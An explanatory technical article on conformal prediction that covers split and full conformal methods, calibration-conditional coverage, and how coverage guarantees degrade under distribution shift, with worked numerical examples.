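# Why distribution-free prediction guarantees weaken under shifted data and for particular inputs, and what that means for deployed models

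## What does a distribution-free guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a model's single prediction into a set of answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one. This prediction set can be a short list of labels (the photograph shows a wolf or a husky) or an interval of values (the delivery will take between 26 and 54 minutes). Its coverage is the probability that it contains the true answer. The user picks a miscoverage level α, the error rate they will accept, and the method aims for coverage of at least 1 − α, or 90% when α = 0.1. The method uses only the model's outputs, so the model can be a linear regression or a very large neural network.

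Statisticians had prediction intervals long before conformal prediction. The textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage if the answers scatter around a linear trend with normally distributed noise. Otherwise, the advertised rate may be wrong. Conformal prediction is distribution-free, meaning that its coverage holds for every distribution the data could come from. Instead of a model of the noise, it requires exchangeability, a condition on the order in which the data arrive. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the idea to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998 and by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders in 1999. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues added split conformal prediction, the version that practitioners use most, in 2002.

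### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction divides the labelled data into two parts, one to train the model and another, called the calibration set, to measure how wrong the model tends to be.

1. Fit any model on the training part.
2. Choose a conformal score s(x, y), a number that grows as a candidate answer y fits the model's prediction for input x less well. For numerical answers the simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between y and the prediction.
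3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, using its true answer.
4. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. For a new input, return every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a courier firm has a model that predicts delivery times, and nine past deliveries that were not used to build it. The model's predictions for those deliveries were off by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 14 minutes. For a 90% target, ⌈0.9 × (9 + 1)⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the ninth smallest error, 14 minutes. If the model predicts 40 minutes for the next delivery, the firm reports an interval from 26 to 54 minutes.

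With eight calibration points instead of nine, the formula gives ⌈0.9 × 9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and the method returns every possible answer. Among nine comparable deliveries (eight old, one new), the new one has a one-in-nine chance of having the largest error. That is about 11%, more than the 10% the firm allows, so no threshold taken from the eight observed errors is high enough.

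The calibration examples have to be separate from the model's training data. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so a threshold based on its training errors would be too low.

The user can choose from many scores in step 2, and Angelopoulos and colleagues regard this choice as the most important decision in practice. The absolute error gives every input an interval of the same width, which is a poor match when some inputs are much noisier than others. Dividing the error by an estimate of the noise at that input lets the width vary. Another option, conformalized quantile regression, starts with the model's estimates of a low and a high quantile of the answer, then moves both outward or inward by the same amount. For classification, a common score is the negative of the probability the model gives to a label, and the prediction set then contains every label above a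 certain probability.

All of these scores give the same guaranteed coverage, but they produce sets of different sizes and shapes. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) showed in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that, when the data are independent draws from one distribution, the score that gives the smallest sets on average is the inverse of the conditional density (one divided by how likely the answer is given the input). Nobody knows that density outside a simulation, but a better model comes closer to it, which helps make the sets smaller.

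### The rank argument

The proof of coverage is short. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new example with its true answer. If these n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and no two are equal, then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

Let k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, or in other words when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or less. The probability of this is

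k / (n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

This is marginal coverage, meaning that the probability is an average over new inputs, their answers and draws of the calibration set. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the same proof in one paragraph, without referring to the model or the form of the distribution.

Rounding up can add only a little, so without ties the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration points and a 90% target the ceiling is 91%. The exact figure moves up and down beneath that ceiling as n grows:

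| Calibration points | Threshold at a 90% target | Coverage without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | infinite (every answer returned) | 100% |
| 9 | largest score | 90% |
| 10 | largest score | 90.9% |
| 18 | largest score | 94.7% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 90% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.01% |

The n + 1 in the formula matters most for small calibration sets. With ten points, 90% coverage requires using the tenth smallest score as the threshold. The ninth smallest covers nine of the ten calibration points, but the new score is one of eleven, and it falls among the lowest nine with probability 9/11, or 82%. Using the tenth smallest raises that probability to 10/11, or 91%.

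Ties between scores can only raise coverage, sometimes by a lot. If a score assigns the same number to every answer, the method always returns every answer, so coverage is 100%. In general, the upper bound on coverage grows by the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. That probability is usually zero when the scores are absolute errors on a continuous scale.

The upper bound limits coverage but not the size of the set. If the courier firm's model predicted very badly, its intervals would still contain the true time about 90% of the time, but its large errors might make them several hours wide.

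### What exchangeability asks of the data

Data points are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. This means that, given the values, every order is equally likely. Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, such as repeated rolls of the same die, are a special case.

Exchangeability restricts how data points can depend on one another, but it does not require independence. Data drawn at random without replacement, for example, are exchangeable but not i.i.d. If an auditor picks 101 patient records at random from a hospital archive of 1,000, using the first 100 for calibration and the last as the test case, the picks depend on one another because no record can be picked twice. Yet every order of the 101 records is equally likely, so the rank argument still holds.

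Mixtures give further cases. For example, a fair coin toss could decide how to generate two numbers, with heads giving two independent fair bits and tails giving a 0 and a 1 in random order. The pairs 01 and 10 then have probability 3/8 each, and 00 and 11 have 1/8 each. Swapping the positions doesn't change these probabilities, so the pair is exchangeable, though Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that it comes neither from i.i.d. sampling nor from drawing without replacement. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. ones, meaning it can be generated by picking a distribution at random and then drawing from it independently. This makes the two conditions nearly equivalent for infinite sequences, but they differ for finite data, which is all anyone has in practice.

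A drifting series is neither i.i.d. nor exchangeable. Suppose the courier's city grows more congested each week while the model stays the same, so that every error is a little larger than the one before. The newest score is then always the highest of the n + 1, so its rank is not uniform, and the interval misses every time for any calibration size of nine or more. Real drift is seldom this regular, but the example shows that the proof does not guarantee even reduced coverage when exchangeability fails.

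Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recalls that Leibniz raised this objection in his letters to Jacob Bernoulli, arguing that causes do not remain constant, so probabilities do not either. Vovk calls the i.i.d. assumption very limited, but says he is still unsure whether it is the right place to start, with realistic cases treated as departures from it.

Shuffling an archive of labelled examples before splitting it into training, calibration and test portions makes those portions exchangeable, even if the archive spans ten years of steady drift. With a large archive, measured coverage on the test portion will therefore usually be close to the target, whether or not next month's inputs resemble the archive. Such a test checks that the code is right, but it gives no evidence that the exchangeability assumption holds in deployment.

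Exchangeability also limits how the developer may use the calibration set. The proof requires the score to be fixed before calibration begins. The calibration examples and the new one need only be exchangeable given the training data, as they are when the data are independent or randomly split. But if the developer compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the smaller error and sets the threshold from the same examples, the n + 1 scores are no longer exchangeable, because the model was chosen using the calibration points but not the new one. The 90% guarantee then no longer holds, a case Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise. Choosing the model on a separate set of examples avoids the problem.

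### What the guarantee does without

Set against that one demanding condition is a list of things that the user does not need.

Once the predictor is fixed, coverage depends on whether the calibration and test scores are exchangeable, not on whether the model is correct (*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, 2026). A bad model makes the intervals wider or the lists of labels longer.

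The guarantee holds for any sample size, whereas many statistical guarantees hold only in the limit as the data grow. But with fewer than nine data points, the method must return every possible value to meet a 90% target.

Conformal prediction does not assume **a smooth or simple distribution**. The answers can have several peaks, heavy tails or sudden jumps, and the noise can differ from input to input. Much of nonparametric statistics also avoids rigid models, but it still assumes some smoothness in order to estimate things such as the average answer at a given input. Conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption because it only bounds how often the prediction set misses the answer, without estimating the distribution.

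Coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is useful. A predictor that ignores the data and returns every possible answer nine times in ten, and nothing the tenth time, has exactly 90% coverage. Its prediction sets are useless, so any claim about coverage needs to include the size of the sets.

### Why another algorithm would not escape

A cleverer procedure is unlikely to offer more than this one on the same assumption, and restating conformal prediction as a statistical test helps show why. For each candidate answer, the test counts how many of the n + 1 scores, including the candidate's own, are at least as high as the candidate's, and divides by n + 1. The result is a p-value for the hypothesis that the data, completed with this candidate, are exchangeable. The prediction set consists of the candidates whose p-value is above α. In the courier example, a delivery time 14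 minutes from the prediction has a p-value of 2/10 and is in the set, while one 15 minutes away has a p-value of 1/10 and is excluded.

Split conformal prediction runs this test with a score fixed in advance. The original version, full conformal prediction, does not split the data. For each candidate answer, it adds the new input paired with that answer to the dataset, refits the model on all n + 1 points and compares their scores. This makes fuller use of the data but takes far more computation. The split version is the special case in which the score does not depend on the dataset.

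The universality theorem applies to any prediction method that ignores the order of its training examples and covers the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α for all exchangeable data. For each such method, there is a score with which full conformal prediction returns exactly the same sets.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by shuffling any n + 1 data points. The shuffled list is exchangeable, so the method, trained on the first n, must cover the last with probability at least 1 − α. Each point is equally likely to come last, so if each is left out in turn and the method is trained on the rest, it covers the omitted point in a share of at least 1 − α of the n + 1 cases. They then score each point 0 if the method covers it when omitted and 1 if it does not. A share of at least 1 − α of the scores are 0, so the conformal threshold is 0, and the conformal set contains exactly the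 answers with score 0, which are the answers the original method returned.

The theorem leaves two exceptions, both limited. One is methods that use the order of the data, for instance by giving fixed, unequal weights to the calibration points. These weighted methods are valid for exchangeable data, and the theorem as just stated doesn't cover them. But Tibshirani and colleagues proved a version without the condition on order. It shows that every method valid for all exchangeable data amounts to a permutation test, which compares the data in their actual order with every other possible order. They count this as conformal prediction in a wider sense.

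The other route is to require validity only for i.i.d. data, a stronger assumption that might allow smaller sets. Any predictor that is valid for i.i.d. data can be converted into a conformal one with little loss in how informative its sets are. This result goes back to Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman, whose version had unspecified constants that kept it from practical use. Vovk's restatement removes those constants.

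The weaknesses of marginal coverage come from the guarantee itself, so any algorithm that offers it under the same assumptions would have them. Doing substantially better requires stronger assumptions about the data or a different guarantee.

### What the 90% is an average of

The most important of those weaknesses lies in the word "marginal". Suppose a system with an advertised coverage of 90% serves two groups of inputs. Group A makes up 80% of them, and the prediction sets contain the true answer 95% of the time. Group B makes up the other 20%, and there the figure is 70%. Overall coverage is

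0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90.

The advertised figure is true, but it poorly describes what anyone in group B can expect. Their sets miss three times in ten, six times as often as the sets in group A. Group B makes up a fifth of the inputs but accounts for 60% of all the misses.

Coverage can differ between groups A and B even when calibration is done correctly, because split conformal prediction applies a single threshold to everyone. More calibration data of the same kind would not remove the difference. If the model fits group B less well, perhaps because the training data contained fewer such examples, group B's scores run higher and more of them exceed the threshold, which lowers its coverage. When the two groups' scores have similar distributions, coverage is nearly equal.

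The theorem allows worse gaps than this. With overall coverage at 90%, group A could have 100% and group B only 50%. A group making up a tenth of the inputs could have no coverage at all if the prediction sets for all other inputs always contained the answer. The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so a particular system's overall coverage can be somewhat above or below the target. No method can guarantee coverage at each individual input in any useful form without further assumptions, although that is what a person relying on one prediction would most like to have.

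## How far can one calibrated system fall below the average?

The 90% in a conformal guarantee is partly an average over all the calibration sets a deployer might have drawn. But the deployer draws only one set, computes a threshold from it and may use that threshold for months. The coverage of the resulting system is called its calibration-conditional coverage (many papers say "training-conditional"). It stays the same until someone recalibrates, as long as the data distribution does not change.

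In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that the average guarantee assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, which they consider infeasible in clinics. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue and calibrated it repeatedly on small sets taken from the remaining images. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the ten-image calibration sets gave a system with coverage below 85%.

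### The distribution of one system's coverage

When the scores are i.i.d. and continuous, this spread has an exact formula. Let F(s) be the probability that a new score is at most s. If the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, S₍ₖ₎, the system's coverage is C = F(S₍ₖ₎).

Now replace each calibration score Sᵢ by Uᵢ = F(Sᵢ), its position in the population on a scale from 0 to 1. These positions are independent and uniformly distributed, whatever the distribution of the scores. F keeps the scores in order, so C is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. It is at most t exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most t, which has probability

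P(C ≤ t) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ (n choose j) tʲ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

This is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean, m = k/(n + 1), is the marginal coverage, and its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 2). If scores can tie, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage tends to be at least as high as this distribution implies.

For a 90% target, the formula gives these figures:

| Calibration points | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
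|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Beta(9, 1) | 9.0 points | 39% | 23% |
| 30 | Beta(28, 3) | 5.2 points | 41% | 15% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 3.0 points | 45% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.9 points | 48% | under 0.001% |

The courier firm with nine past deliveries therefore has almost a one-in-four chance that its system will cover less than 85% of future deliveries. With ten calibration points, coverage follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution, so the chance that it falls below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. This is close to the 19% that Kladny and colleagues measured, so the size of the calibration set explains their result without anything specific to medical images.

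More calibration data make large shortfalls rare, but small ones remain common. Even with 1,000 points, nearly half of all calibration sets leave a system's coverage slightly below its 90% target, because the distribution of coverage is centred almost exactly on that target. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration points, so halving it takes about four times as many labelled examples.

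### Buying confidence with a higher threshold

A deployer can raise the threshold to make a claim about their own system. To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%, they choose the smallest rank k for which Beta(k, n + 1 − k) puts at most 5% of its probability below 0.90.

With 100 calibration points, the usual threshold is the 91st smallest score. Using the 95th leaves a 5.8% chance of coverage below 90%, slightly above the 5% limit, so the deployer uses the 96th, which lowers that chance to 2.4% and raises average coverage to 95%. With 1,000 points, the rank rises from 901 to 916, and average coverage is only 91.5%. The extra confidence requires larger prediction sets, but the increase in size shrinks as the calibration set grows. With fewer than 29 points, no finite threshold is high enough, since even using the largest of 28 scores leaves a 0.9²⁸ = 5.2% chance of coverage below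 90%.

Statisticians call this a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. It has one number for the coverage and another for the confidence in it. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, trace the idea to the tolerance limits that Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s. They also restate a simpler bound that Vovk proved in 2012. With probability at least 1 − δ, the miscoverage of a split conformal system is at most

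α + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

This bound is convenient in proofs but loose for small calibration sets. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 12 percentage points, so a user would have to set α below zero to offset it. The exact calculation gives an offset of only about five points.

Kladny and colleagues consider guarantees of this kind informative only for very large calibration sets. Their view is fair for ten calibration points, where the ordinary threshold guarantees only 74% coverage with 95% confidence, but it seems too pessimistic for 200, where the guaranteed coverage is about 86%.

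Even with a higher threshold, the guarantee is only for coverage averaged over inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) extends bounds that specify both a coverage level and the probability of reaching it to coverage at particular inputs.

### Why exchangeability is not enough

Exchangeability was enough for marginal coverage, but the Beta distribution relied on independent scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the quantiles of the calibration scores must converge close to the population quantiles, which exchangeability alone does not ensure.

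Coverage for one calibrated system can fall to zero even when average coverage is about 90%. In one example, an auditor randomly orders an archive of exactly 101 records, all with different scores, then calibrates on the first 100 and tests on the last. Every order is equally likely, so marginal coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. But the first 100 records determine which one is left. Given the calibration set, the last record is either certainly covered or certainly missed, so coverage is 100% with probability 90.1% and zero with probability 9.9%. A larger archive would have the same problem if all but one record were used for calibration.

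This example works because the population is finite. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Marques F. for test samples that can grow without limit and remain exchangeable with the calibration scores. As the test sample grows, the share of covered points converges to a random value with the same Beta distribution as before. Exchangeability can therefore be enough to establish that distribution for a system with a steady supply of new cases.

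Near-duplicates in the calibration set are probably a more common problem. Ramos and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which independent units, such as patients or videos, each contribute several identical scores. Suppose that 1,000 calibration frames come from 100 videos, ten from each, and the system will be used on new videos. The 901st smallest score is then the 91st smallest among the videos, and coverage follows Beta(91, 10), as it would with 100 independent calibration points. The raised threshold, the 916th smallest score, would give 95% confidence in 90% coverage if all 1,000 frames were independent, but here it gives only 68%. A deployer with data like these should use the number of videos as the calibration sample size.

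### Full conformal prediction can fail completely

Bian and Barber proved that full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer, has no guarantee for a single training set like that of the split version. Their theorem covers any data distribution in which no single input value has positive probability. For every such distribution there is a fitting algorithm, indifferent to the order of its data, with which coverage is at most 1/n² with probability at least

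α − 6√(log n / n).

With a million training points and α = 0.1, this means more than 7% of training sets give almost no coverage. The rest can give nearly full coverage, which keeps the average at 90%.

The proof uses an artificial algorithm that assigns each input a whole number from 0 to M − 1, with each number equally likely. To predict for a given point, it adds up the numbers of all the other points and takes the remainder after dividing by M. If the remainder falls in a fixed range covering slightly less than a share α of the possible values, the algorithm predicts an extremely large value. Otherwise it predicts zero.

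For every new point, the sum covers the whole training set, so the hand always stops in the same place. With probability close to α, that place is in the marked sector, and every new prediction is absurd. For a training point, the sum leaves out that point's own position, so the hand stops in different places for different points. Less than a fraction α of the training predictions are absurd, so the threshold stays low. When the new predictions are absurd, the method therefore misses nearly every new answer.

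A system calibrated by split conformal prediction is unlikely to fall far below the average coverage if its calibration set is large. The model is fixed before calibration, so the calibration scores are independent given the model, and their quantiles vary less as the calibration set grows. This argument does not apply to full conformal prediction, where every score depends on every data point.

The same theorem holds for the jackknife+. This method refits the model n times, leaving out one point each time, and builds its interval from the resulting errors and predictions. CV+ leaves out whole blocks of data instead. It does have a guarantee for single training sets if the blocks are large, but only at a miscoverage of about 2α.

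No one would use the clock algorithm, so Bian and Barber also ran a simulation with ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They used 500 training points, a tiny penalty of 0.0001 and between 125 and 1,000 input variables, with 200 trials for each number of variables. Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ had miscoverage close to 10% in most settings. With 500 variables, as many as training points, a large fraction of trials had miscoverage well above 10%. The fitted model is highly unstable in that setting, so small changes in the training data greatly alter its predictions. Split conformal prediction trained on 250 points, so its unstable case was 250 variables, but its coverage stayed near the target even there.

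### What stability restores

Bian and Barber conjectured that stability would rule out such failures, and Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, proved it. They measure stability by β, the average change in a prediction when about m further points join the training data. For full conformal prediction the prediction in question is for a point in the training set, and for the jackknife+ it is for a new point. They also enlarge the prediction sets slightly, by adding a margin γ to the allowed error. Writing ε for the cube root of 2β/γ, miscoverage is then below

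α + 3√(log(1/δ) / (2 min(n, m))) + 2ε

with probability at least 1 − 3δ − ε.

The result is more useful as an explanation than as a source of numbers. To keep ε at 0.01, the average change in a prediction must be no more than one two-millionth of the margin γ. The square-root term also requires m to be large, but adding more points usually changes the predictions more. The condition is milder in the limit of large samples, where only the effect of adding a single point has to vanish.

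A user also has to know that their algorithm is stable. Liang and Barber cite Kim and Barber's proof that no assumption-free test can certify stability much more reliably than random guessing. Some algorithms, including ridge regression, are stable by design. However, *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) gives a stability bound for ridge regression that is inversely proportional to the penalty, so it guarantees little at the simulation's penalty of 0.0001. For a large neural network, split conformal prediction is the safer choice because its guarantee does not depend on stability.

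### Confidence in the wrong number

All these bounds describe coverage on data distributed like the calibration data. Ramos and colleagues show that if the deployment scores have a different distribution, each possible value of coverage moves to a new value, which depends on how the two distributions differ. More calibration data then reduces the spread in coverage but does not bring its centre back to the intended level.

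In one example, normally distributed errors become 10% larger after calibration, which lowers coverage by about three points. With 1,000 calibration points and the threshold raised to rank 916, the chance that the system has at least 90% coverage falls much further, from 95% to about 4%.

Weighting the calibration scores can correct for a known change in which inputs occur, but it makes the coverage of a single system less certain. In Pournaderi and Xiang's bound for split conformal prediction, the fastest-growing part of the error term is proportional to B/√n, where B is the largest likelihood ratio and n is the number of calibration points. If some inputs become ten times as common, keeping that part constant takes 100 times as many calibration points.

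### A month of failures

A system's errors are also correlated because its predictions share one calibration set. If the threshold is too low, every prediction is more likely to miss. Misses are independent given the calibration set, but a forecast made before calibration must account for their unknown shared miss rate. When coverage follows the Beta distribution, the correlation between any two misses is 1/(n + 2), which is less than 0.01 for n = 100.

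Over many predictions this small correlation dominates. The number of misses among N predictions follows a Beta-binomial distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes for coverage measured on a finite test set. If p is the average miss rate, the standard deviation of the count is

√(N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)/(n + 2)]).

A system with 100 calibration points that makes 10,000 predictions in a month should miss about 990 times on average. If the misses were independent, the standard deviation would be 30, but because the predictions all share one calibration set, it is about 300. With 1,000 calibration points, it is still about 100.

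A system with 100 calibration points has roughly a 15% chance of a month with 1,300 or more misses, even if the data hasn't drifted. An engineer might still conclude that it had, because 1,300 would be ten standard deviations above the mean if the misses were independent. The next month would probably have a similar number, usually within about 100 of the first, because the threshold is the same. The remedy is to recalibrate on a larger set, since the excess misses won't average out over time.

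## How much coverage is lost when deployment data differ from calibration data?

A large calibration set keeps coverage near its target only while new cases resemble the calibration data. After a shift, coverage can fall almost to zero, stay the same or rise, depending on how the shift changes the scores.

### The step that fails

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) splits the rank argument into two steps, which makes the argument's weak point easy to find. The paper calls a data point strange if its score is among the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ largest of all n + 1 scores, so the prediction set misses the true value exactly when the new point is strange.

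The first step is to show by counting that at most α(n + 1) points in any list of numbers can be strange. The second step uses exchangeability, which makes every point equally likely to be strange.

With 99 calibration scores, one new point and a 90% target, the ten highest-scoring of the 100 points count as strange. Without a shift, the new point is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 10% chance of being one of those ten. After a shift, ten points still count as strange, but a new point from a noisier distribution may be one of them in 20% or 40% of cases, which reduces coverage to 80% or 60%.

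### The exact loss

Let T be the threshold, and let F_P(t) and F_Q(t) be the probabilities that a score is at most t under the calibration distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. As before, the system's coverage on data like the calibration data is F_P(T). In deployment it is F_Q(T), the formula given in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026). The shift costs exactly

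F_P(T) − F_Q(T).

Only the probability of scoring at or below T matters. Suppose that, after calibration, every error below the threshold halves and every error above it doubles. The score distribution is now very different, but coverage is still 90%, because no error has crossed the threshold. (The misses are worse than before, which coverage does not measure.)

For a case with a loss, suppose a model's errors are normally distributed around zero and the calibration set is very large. A 90% target then gives a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations. If the spread of the errors grows by half, the same threshold is only 1.645/1.5 = 1.097 of the new standard deviations, and a normal error falls within that range about 73% of the time. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

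| Spread of the errors in deployment | Coverage with a 90% target | Coverage with a 99% target |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth smaller | 96.0% | 99.9% |
| Unchanged | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| A tenth larger | 86.5% | 98.1% |
| Half as large again | 72.7% | 91.4% |
| Doubled | 58.9% | 80.2% |

The 99% target loses fewer points of coverage than the 90% target, but its miss rate grows by a larger factor. When the spread doubles, misses become about four times as common under the 90% target and about 20 times as common under the 99% target. A deployer who chose 99% because errors are serious may care more about the twentyfold increase in misses than about the points of coverage lost.

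A shift can also raise coverage, as the first row shows, but the intervals are then wider than they need to be. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will raise or lower coverage.

### What can change between calibration and deployment

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same. Suppose a bank calibrates a credit model on a mix of 80% city and 20% rural applicants, then opens more rural branches. If the prediction sets cover 95% of city cases and 70% of rural ones, coverage is 90% on the calibration mix. It falls to 82.5% when half the applicants are rural and to 70% when all of them are. If the bank closed its rural branches instead, coverage would rise to 95%.

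Overall coverage is an average over inputs, and covariate shift changes only how much each input counts in that average. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a method with 90% coverage at every input would therefore have 90% overall coverage under any covariate shift.

Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, while the distribution of inputs given each answer stays the same. A clinic might calibrate a diagnostic model in summer, when 5% of its patients with a cough have influenza, and keep using it in an epidemic, when 40% do. Patients with influenza look the same as before. If the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 52% of influenza patients and 92% of the others, coverage is 90% in summer and 76% in the epidemic.

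Under concept shift, the relationship between input and answer changes. If the courier's city lowers its speed limit, the same route at the same hour takes longer. Suppose the model's errors were normal and centred on zero, and the new limit lengthens every trip by one standard deviation of those errors. Coverage then falls from 90% to about 74%, although the addresses, parcels and drivers stay the same.

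The scoring system can also change while the data stay the same. A software vendor might replace an image classifier with a version that spreads its probabilities more evenly over the labels. The new version's top answer may be correct just as often, but it gives the true label a lower probability, so scores rise and more of them exceed the old threshold. This failure is the easiest to repair because the deployer can score the stored calibration examples with the new model and compute a new threshold without collecting new labels, provided that the vendor did not train the new model on those examples.

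Deployments often combine several of these changes. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, stress that every kind of shift affects coverage through the distribution of the scores, so the exact formula applies to all of them. The kind of shift matters more for choosing a correction. For example, likelihood-ratio weights are practical mainly for covariate and label shift.

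### A bound from total variation distance

A deployer can't calculate the loss directly from the formula because F_Q describes scores that depend on answers nobody has seen yet. Theorists therefore bound the loss by a distance between the two distributions. They usually use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no values in common.

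For i.i.d. calibration data and an independent new point, the proof is short. Once calibration has fixed T, "the score is at most T" is a single event, with probability F_P(T) before the shift and F_Q(T) after it. By definition, these two probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance. This is true for every value of T, so it is also true on average over calibration sets, and

coverage in deployment ≥ 1 − α − d_TV(P, Q).

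We can measure the distance between the score distributions instead of the full data distributions. The score distance is never larger, because any event that distinguishes the score distributions also distinguishes the data distributions.

In the normal example with errors 1.5 times as large, the total variation distance between the old and new absolute errors is 0.194. The bound then guarantees 70.6% coverage for the 90% target, close to the true 72.7%. For the 99% target it guarantees only 79.6%, although true coverage is 91.4%. The bound is looser there because it subtracts the same 19.4 percentage points from every target. That is the largest loss at any target, and in this example it occurs at a target of about 77%.

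### When every data point may have its own distribution

That proof assumes that all calibration points come from one distribution and that the new point is independent of them. Both assumptions can fail in a time series, where each month may have its own distribution and neighbouring days may be correlated. Barber and colleagues proved a bound that assumes nothing about the joint distribution of the data. It also lets the deployer give more weight to some calibration points than to others.

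Angelopoulos and colleagues call the method fixed-weight conformal prediction. The deployer gives each calibration point i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new point a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives shares w̃ᵢ that sum to 1. The threshold is the smallest value t for which the calibration scores at or below t have at least 1 − α of the total weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary split conformal prediction. The deployer has to choose the weights without looking at the data, for example from the age of each point.

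Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores in order, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new score and score i have swapped places. The bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ d_TV(S, Sⁱ).

The proof extends the two-step rank argument:

1. In any list of n + 1 numbers with these weights, call a position strange if its number exceeds the weighted 1 − α quantile of the list. The strange positions together hold at most α of the weight.
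2. Pick a position K at random, with probability w̃ᵢ for position i, independently of the data. Swap the new score with the one in position K. (If K is the new point's own position, nothing moves.)
3. Suppose the prediction set misses. The new score is then above the threshold, which the method computes as if the new score were infinite. Taking the quantile of the swapped list instead moves weight from infinity to finite scores, and this can only lower the quantile. Position K now holds the new score, so it is strange in the swapped list.
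4. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the sum, over all positions i, of w̃ᵢ times the probability that position i is strange in Sⁱ.
5. Replacing Sⁱ with S changes each of these probabilities by at most d_TV(S, Sⁱ). What remains is the expected weight of the strange positions in S, which is at most α by the first step.

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two scores does not change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and fixed weights cause no loss of coverage. Barber and colleagues also show that, when the scores are distinct, coverage exceeds the target by less than the same sum plus the new point's share of the weight.

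If the data points are independent, d_TV(S, Sⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of point i and the new point. With equal weights and i.i.d. calibration data, the resulting bound on coverage loss is almost twice the simple bound.

The bound can be small even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. In one of the paper's examples, a yes-or-no answer is slightly more likely to be "yes" at even-numbered steps than at odd-numbered ones. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the distributions of any two points differ by at most 0.02, so ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target keeps at least 86% coverage. In a long enough series, a statistician could detect the alternation almost with certainty, so no exchangeable distribution comes close to describing the data. The bound is still small because the proof relies on swapping only one pair of points, which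 hardly changes the distribution of the series.

### Weights that favour recent data

For data that drift over time, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink geometrically with age. A point k steps old gets weight ρᵏ, for some ρ below 1. Suppose the data points are independent and that a point k steps old is at a total variation distance of at most εk from the new one. The coverage gap is then at most

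2ε / (1 − ρ).

With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, the bound is two percentage points. Under the same drift, equal weights on 1,000 calibration points would give a bound of ten points, because the average calibration point is about 500 steps old.

A smaller ρ lowers the bound further but leaves less data to set the threshold. With ρ = 0.99, the weights add up to at most 100, so the new point has about 1% of the total. With ρ = 0.9, they add up to less than 10, so the new point has more than 10%. The calibration scores then have less than 90% of the weight, so a 90% target gives an infinite threshold, however many calibration points there are. Setting every calibration weight to zero reduces the coverage gap to zero, but only by returning every possible answer.

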